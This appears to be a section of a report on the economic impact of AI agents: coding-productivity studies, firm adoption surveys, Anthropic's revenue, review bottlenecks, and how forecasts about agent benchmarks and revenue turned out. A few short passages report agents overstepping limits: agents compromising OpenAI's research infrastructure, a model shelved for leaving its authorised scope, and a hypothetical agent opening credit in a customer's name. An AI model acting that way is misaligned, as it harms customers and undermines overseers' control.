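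Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do later in the process, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows how strong the effect is. If C is the amount of code and H is the human work that follows, output is

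Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Starting from C = H, doubling the code without adding human work raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount would raise it only slightly more.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. They found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data are consistent with either explanation.

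A developer might adopt an AI tool just as she starts a big project, and the project would then explain some of the extra code. Demirer and colleagues tested for this sort of problem by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. They also found no difference in trend between the two groups before adoption. These checks make a large effect on coding fairly convincing. The 30% is harder to interpret because a count of releases misses any increase in what each release contains, and the study excludes software that companies build for their own use.

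### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI tools and didn't limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

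Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Averaged over all the months since adoption, estimates of the increase range from about 14% to 42% depending on the method, and one near the lower end could be due to chance. He and colleagues think the methods behind the low estimates understate a gain that grows with use.

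The records suggest that few engineers met such a target by splitting their work into more pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes both increased faster than pull requests in general, though some of the fixes may repair mistakes that AI made.

The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so this isn't a randomised experiment. METR ran one in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that the developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial was small and its tools are now out of date, so it is weak evidence about current agents, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time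 AI saves them.

Who benefits is also unclear. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that estimated the productivity gain at 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers. He et al. found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. Newer agents may have helped beginners catch up, or the beginners at the company they studied may be unusually good.

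### Adoption and profit

Evidence from other kinds of work comes mostly from surveys. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Yet only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same as the 39% that Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported from the previous survey.

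These figures don't show that large firms scaled agents and earned nothing from them, because the 40% covers agents at large organisations, while the 37% covers AI of every kind at organisations of every size. A yes-or-no question also misses growth in a firm's gain, such as from 1% of profit to 4%. But the share of respondents who reported a significant benefit worth at least 5% of profit also stayed at about 6%, so there is no sign of a surge among the most successful users.

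Executives elsewhere report even less effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. At one extreme is the US Census Bureau's survey of employers, which runs every two weeks and whose results are collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At the other is a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had completed its training programme for small businesses, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) and *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). The table also includes the Census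 Bureau's results for large firms, from Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

| Who answered | What counts as use | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employers of all sizes | Any AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US employers with at least 250 staff | Any AI in the past two weeks | 40.7% | Willison |
| Executives in four countries | Active use of AI by the firm | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
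| Graduates of Goldman Sachs's programme | Any AI | 86% | The Tribune |
| AI users among those graduates | AI agents | 18% | The Tribune |

Only the last row is about agents. The other figures include a great many chatbots, so they are a poor measure of how far agents have spread. Most US firms are very small, so the share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work at one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

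The Census Bureau's figure for AI use among all employers rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Earlier results aren't comparable, because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services". After an executive order, it changed the wording again in October and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many firms.

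### What customers pay

Revenue avoids some of the problems with surveys because customers have to spend money. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. US rules for these filings require audited annual accounts but allow unaudited half-year accounts, so the 2026 figure deserves slightly more caution. Companies often also quote "run-rate" revenue, which scales a recent period's revenue up to a full year. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) notes that the filing left this figure blank.

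The filing also reports a "net revenue retention" of about 900%, roughly meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. Auditors don't normally check such measures, but if this one is accurate, it is good evidence that customers who have tried Anthropic's models want more of them. Anthropic also wasn't selling far below cost, since its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, small compared with its revenue. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.

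High revenue doesn't show that customers profited from what they bought. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or from less than $2 to about $19 per pull request. Anthropic received this revenue regardless of what the pull requests were worth to the company.

### How often people step in

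OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives figures on how the company's own research staff use coding agents. It reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded on 60 out of 100 tasks of that length, fewer than 30 would meet the working threshold's condition that nobody helps.

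OpenAI used an AI system to classify the tasks, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. The figure also doesn't measure how much help the agents needed. A researcher might count as intervening whether she changes her mind about a chart or spends an hour finding the agent's mistake. And researchers presumably hand over the tasks they think agents can do, so agents might need more help with an ordinary selection of work.

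OpenAI's staff evidently find agents worth using even with this supervision. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing per day at OpenAI's public prices. Neither figure measures what the agents achieved, and a company that develops the models has unusual reasons to use them heavily. But an agent that fails the autonomy condition can still be useful to someone who is there to correct it.

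### From a capable agent to a useful one

The amount of work to check can grow faster than the number of people who can check it. At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later had to undo didn't rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but this measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain.

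Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. Reviewing AI-generated code properly seems to take more effort, which many projects avoid by skipping the review.

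Cost also limits the use of agents. About one in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said that running costs, such as fees for using the models, had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Respondents who reported the largest profits from AI were about three times as likely as the others to report this problem with coding agents, perhaps because they had found more worthwhile work for the agents to do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the fees are still modest compared with an engineer's wages, at $19 per pull request.

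Tighter permissions make agents safer to use but can slow the work. An agent can't return a kettle without access to the customer's account, but that access also lets it cancel her other orders. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with significant extra restrictions. Its computing use for one kind of training fell sharply while teams adapted.

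An agent may also exceed its authorised task, for example by opening a credit account in a customer's name when her card fails. GAIA and WebArena don't score this. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). One reported reason was that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Even a very capable model can therefore produce no value for customers if its developer doesn't trust it enough to sell it.

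Legal uncertainty may also make firms cautious. If a hotel's price-comparison agent accepts an offer for 500 kettles, it may be unclear whether the hotel has to buy them. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), Anthropic warns in its filing that it is unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the organisation using it, or whether contractual limits on liability will hold up. Insurance may not cover the losses either. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning doesn't show how many firms have held back for this reason.

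Even a reliable agent may save little time if the work around it stays the same. If an agent writes a quotation in five minutes but the manager approves quotations only on Fridays, the customer still waits until Friday. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three quarters of the respondents with the largest profits from AI said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned some of its work, compared with a quarter of the others. That first group had only 92 respondents, well-run firms may be better at both redesigning work and making a profit, and McKinsey sells advice on this kind of change. Still, the result fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that the stages of work done by people limit the gains.

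### Are agents weak, or are firms slow?

The gap between high benchmark scores and modest economic effects has two common explanations. Agents may be less capable than their scores suggest, or firms may not yet have learned to use what agents can already do.

The strongest evidence that agents are less capable comes from organisations where adoption is no longer the problem. OpenAI's researchers know the models well and have plenty of computing, but they still step in on most of the longer tasks that succeed. At He and colleagues' company, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by April 2026, yet the main estimate of the gain is 46%. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Benchmarks like WebArena use tidy sites that start each task in the same state, so a weakness on old,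 untidy code would be easy to miss. But the newer projects also use more modern programming tools, so the age of the code may not be the cause of the difference. The low scores on finished freelance projects also support the view that agents are less capable, since a firm's slow habits could not have affected those scores.

Part of the evidence for slow adoption is how few firms use agents at all. Three quarters of US employers report no recent use of AI, and most of the small-business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who use AI still rely on chatbots. Firms also seem to be adopting AI about as fast as they intend to. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper in which just over 20% of businesses surveyed in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did so. This suggests that firms have not been trying AI and giving up in large numbers, though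 some may have avoided it because they had heard that agents were unreliable.

Experience may also matter. At the company He and colleagues studied, a developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept rising as she used it more. This could mean that people need months to learn how to work with agents. But the models were also improving during those months, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. When they tested a made-up release date, in a month when no new model came out, they found a jump in output as large as those after the real releases.

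Slow adoption probably explains most of the gap across the whole economy, because an agent can't raise output at a firm that doesn't use it. But it doesn't explain the modest gains among heavy users well. For them, unreliable agents and the effort of checking the agents' work seem to matter more. Other firms that adopted agents would run into the same problems, and most have fewer programmers to fix them.

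## Forecasting record: predictions about agents and how they came out

Since 2024, forecasters have made dated, numerical predictions about what agents would be able to do and how much customers would pay for AI. Many of those dates have passed. Most of the settled predictions are about benchmark scores, because anyone can look those up.

### The best GAIA score before 2025

When romeodean posted the Metaculus question about GAIA on 24 March 2024, the best agent, which used GPT-4 Turbo, answered about a third of the benchmark's questions (32.33% as of 15 March). Manifold, a prediction market, hosted a matching question with detailed rules. It would resolve to the best average score by an AI system without human assistance on GAIA's secret test set, using public results from before 1 January 2025. The official leaderboard was the main source, but results in papers could also count. Developers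 could improve a model in any way after its initial training.

Nineteen people made forecasts on Metaculus. The displayed community forecast is 65, and the question resolved at 65.12. The question stayed open until 31 December, when the winning score was probably already on the leaderboard. A related question about a test of graduate-level science, *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (2024), shows a forecast of 87.6 and a result of 87.7. Both forecasts missed by only about a tenth of a point, which is much more likely to reflect late revisions than foresight in March.

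Forecasts from the first few days would be a better test. Metaculus set 27 March 2024 as the date for a "spot" score, which grades the forecast a person held on that date. Forecasters had little data then. GPT-4 with plugins had scored 15% in November 2023, and a straight line from that score through March's 32.33% reaches roughly 75% by the end of 2024, about ten points too high. By September, Trase led the leaderboard with 35.55%. A line from March through that score would have predicted about 37%, which is 28 points too low. The later forecast would have been worse because nearly all of the year's progress came in its last few months.

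One surviving early forecast was much too high. In February 2025, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a community forecast of 65.7% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the middle half of the predicted range ran from 52% to 78.5%. The best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. Only 15 people had forecast, but the example shows how far a community forecast can be from the result ten months ahead.

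### When would agents match people?

In early 2025, a post on Hugging Face plotted agents' scores on GAIA's test set and projected that they would match the human baseline in early 2026. This was about right for agents that combined several models, which had narrowly passed the baseline by April 2026. It was too optimistic for agents that used a single model, which were still well short in August. The post didn't specify whether combining models was allowed.

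In *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of how AI might develop month by month, co-authors Kokotajlo and Lifland predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, compared with 38% for OpenAI's Operator and 70% for a typical skilled non-expert. OSWorld has 361 tasks on a Linux desktop, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. Epoch AI reports that the median task takes six clicks, text entries or keyboard commands, so the typical task barely passes a threshold of more than five steps.

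The human standard was less firm than the forecast implied. The scenario puts a skilled non-expert at 70% in an earlier note and 80% in a later one. The original human baseline, from college students, was 72%.

According to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% on OSWorld on 29 September, and an agent that used GPT-5 and picked the best of ten runs reached 70% on 3 October. If "mid-2025" means August, the forecast came true about a month late. But OSWorld's creators had revised most of its tasks in July. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the old version and 36% on the new one, while Operator's score fell from 38% to 31%. One commenter estimated that the best agent would have scored about 55.6% on the version that Kokotajlo and Lifland had in mind, which would make the forecast more than nine points too high, but later conceded that the two versions might not differ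 much in difficulty.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The largest shortfall was in software repair, where the project had expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and the best agent got 74.5%. The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concern computing power, and weighting all 15 equally raises the average pace to 75%.

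The scenario also predicted that agents would be impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and slow to find widespread use. The authors judge these predictions broadly correct, and they are more relevant to an employer than an OSWorld score. But the scenario didn't specify how unreliable the agents would be or how many users would count as widespread use, so an independent reader could hardly have proved the predictions wrong.

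### Good on benchmarks, poor on revenue

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to make forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters. The group was unusually bullish, since half of them expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
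|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

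The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low and later ones were somewhat too high, so the overall median fell in between.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting value, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December, the three companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the December figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the result.

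Forecasters were also overconfident about revenue. The survey let them give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 86% of the ranges for OSWorld but only 58% of those for revenue.

Epoch AI suggests that AI may matter even more than this bullish group believed. The revenue result is evidence against the view that benchmark scores rise quickly while customers lose interest. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the revenue includes chatbot subscriptions.

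AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* concludes that the world is "naively" on track for human-level machine intelligence in 2030, because that was the group's median date and its benchmark forecasts were about right. The same survey gives a good reason to doubt this, since forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores mean, so the scores don't show whose timeline is right.

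### Cotra's forecasts: software, a birthday party and a wedding

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, but she reports in Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, which she predicted would be about $17 billion. Conventional wisdom is that people make the opposite error, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating practical value, and she felt she had done so herself in earlier years.

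In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called her January forecast much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence (2026) and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. She based this partly on the noisy 12-hour estimate and partly on Opus 4.6 having solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, though it solved only four of them reliably.

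It may be impossible to tell which forecast was better. Both exceed the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably, so the 24-hour forecast could come true without anyone being able to show it. Cotra anticipated this problem in January, when she made "too long to measure" part of her forecast.

In each of five areas, she also chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and one that she thought had about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her mid-August assessment.

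| Area | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player | Not done |
| Organising events | A child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | A wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A festival-style film of over ten minutes | Not done |
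| Designing games | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | A very good text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Overall, Cotra thought AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but organising events was an exception. The party task requires an agent to agree a date, send invitations, track replies, and order enough food and a cake within a budget. Cotra knew of no clear case of an agent doing the whole job, although each part sounds easy for a current agent.

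She asked two AI models whether an agent had organised such a party. One answered that it had probably happened without anyone publishing the fact, and the other that it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards the second view, but added that agents might be able to do it if somebody spent more on the setup than a child's party is worth. She was much more confident about the wedding, because companies have an obvious incentive to offer one and she would have expected to hear about the first. She thought agents' poor reliability and judgement would matter a great deal for a project of that size.

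Cotra acknowledges that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. An olympiad problem, for example, has an agreed solution and a marking scheme, while planning a wedding can involve unforeseen problems, such as a florist who stops answering emails. Progress on these tasks may therefore exaggerate progress on work in general.

### Forecasting capability and forecasting adoption

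The lack of a birthday party organised by an agent doesn't show whether agents can't organise one or people haven't asked them to. Economic forecasts have the same difficulty. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that any such forecast combines a forecast of what AI can do with one of how it spreads through the economy.

Two forecasters can give the same overall probability while disagreeing about the steps behind it. Suppose Anna and Ben each give a 20% chance that agents will place a tenth of all online kettle orders by the end of 2028. Anna multiplies an 80% chance that agents will be good enough by a 25% chance that shoppers will then use them that much. Ben reverses the two figures. If a trustworthy test then shows that agents are good enough, Anna should raise her forecast to 25% and Ben should raise his to 80%.

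Karger and colleagues separated the two parts by describing three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asking what would happen to the economy in each. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI matches people on cost and reliability, so the scenarios already rule out two of the usual reasons for not using an agent.

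The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports the answers of 69 economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%. (The institute's regular panel of AI experts gave a similar rapid scenario 23%, according to *Introducing LEAP*.) Yet the economists' median forecast for annual US GDP growth was 2.5%, only slightly above official projections. They mentioned the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the time needed to build power plants and data centres, and an ageing population.

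Even in the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast was only 3.5%. If the overall forecast is an average of the scenarios weighted by probability, the other two must average about 2.3%, and raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would lift overall growth only to about 2.9%. This estimate is rough because medians don't average exactly, but it helps explain why Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed less about how fast AI would improve than about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, which better benchmarks alone wouldn't settle.

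The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecasts AI capability. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, expected it by 2028. For the end of 2026, the median forecast of the task length AI could handle at that success rate was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was still open.

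An earlier panel forecast became outdated even faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores may be lower, but the expert panel evidently tends to guess too low on software.

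For adoption, the panel forecast the share of US work hours in which people get help from generative AI. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reproduces the question and gives expert medians from before November 2025 of 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. The question will resolve based on a later edition of a St. Louis Fed study, or a similar study selected by appointed experts. The measure includes simple chatbot use, such as tidying up an email, so the share could double without agents, and agents could take over a good deal of work without changing it much.

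The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, most likely around 2050 if it happens at all. This definition is much closer to "economically useful" than a GAIA score, but the panel has to vote on whether a system meets it, because no test covers every occupation.

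### Were the easy questions worth asking?

The GAIA question was easy to settle because it specified the benchmark questions, the main source and the deadline in advance. But such rules can fail when the benchmark or the recorded result changes. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* asked people to bet on score ranges, with the answer based on the AI Digest's figure. That figure later rose from 66.3% to 72.6%, which moves the answer from the 60–70% range to 70–80%. The rules also excluded systems with unfair advantages over the people who set the human baseline, which requires a judgment about whether ten attempts at a task are unfair.

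Forecasters have learned to plan for such changes. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* will count a new set of METR tasks if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. This is sensible, though people could disagree about what is "comparable".

The questions that were easy to settle showed how fast agents were improving. Anyone who thought in March 2024 that agents would stay near 32% on GAIA was proved wrong within a year. But a score of 65% was compatible with almost any view about whether agents were useful, so knowing it in advance would have helped an employer very little. Forecasters learned more from the revenue question, which was nearly as easy to settle, because the result showed that bullish and cautious people had made the same mistake.

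The birthday party would be even more informative about unaided work, and a forecaster could make it almost as easy to settle by specifying a trial in advance. An independent group could recruit 30 families, give an agent $400 for each party, forbid anyone to help it, and have the parents grade the result against a list they had agreed on beforehand. A second forecast could cover how many of those families would pay for the agent the following year. The parties would cost $12,000 in total, the same as the maximum budget for running one agent through the Remote Labor Index.
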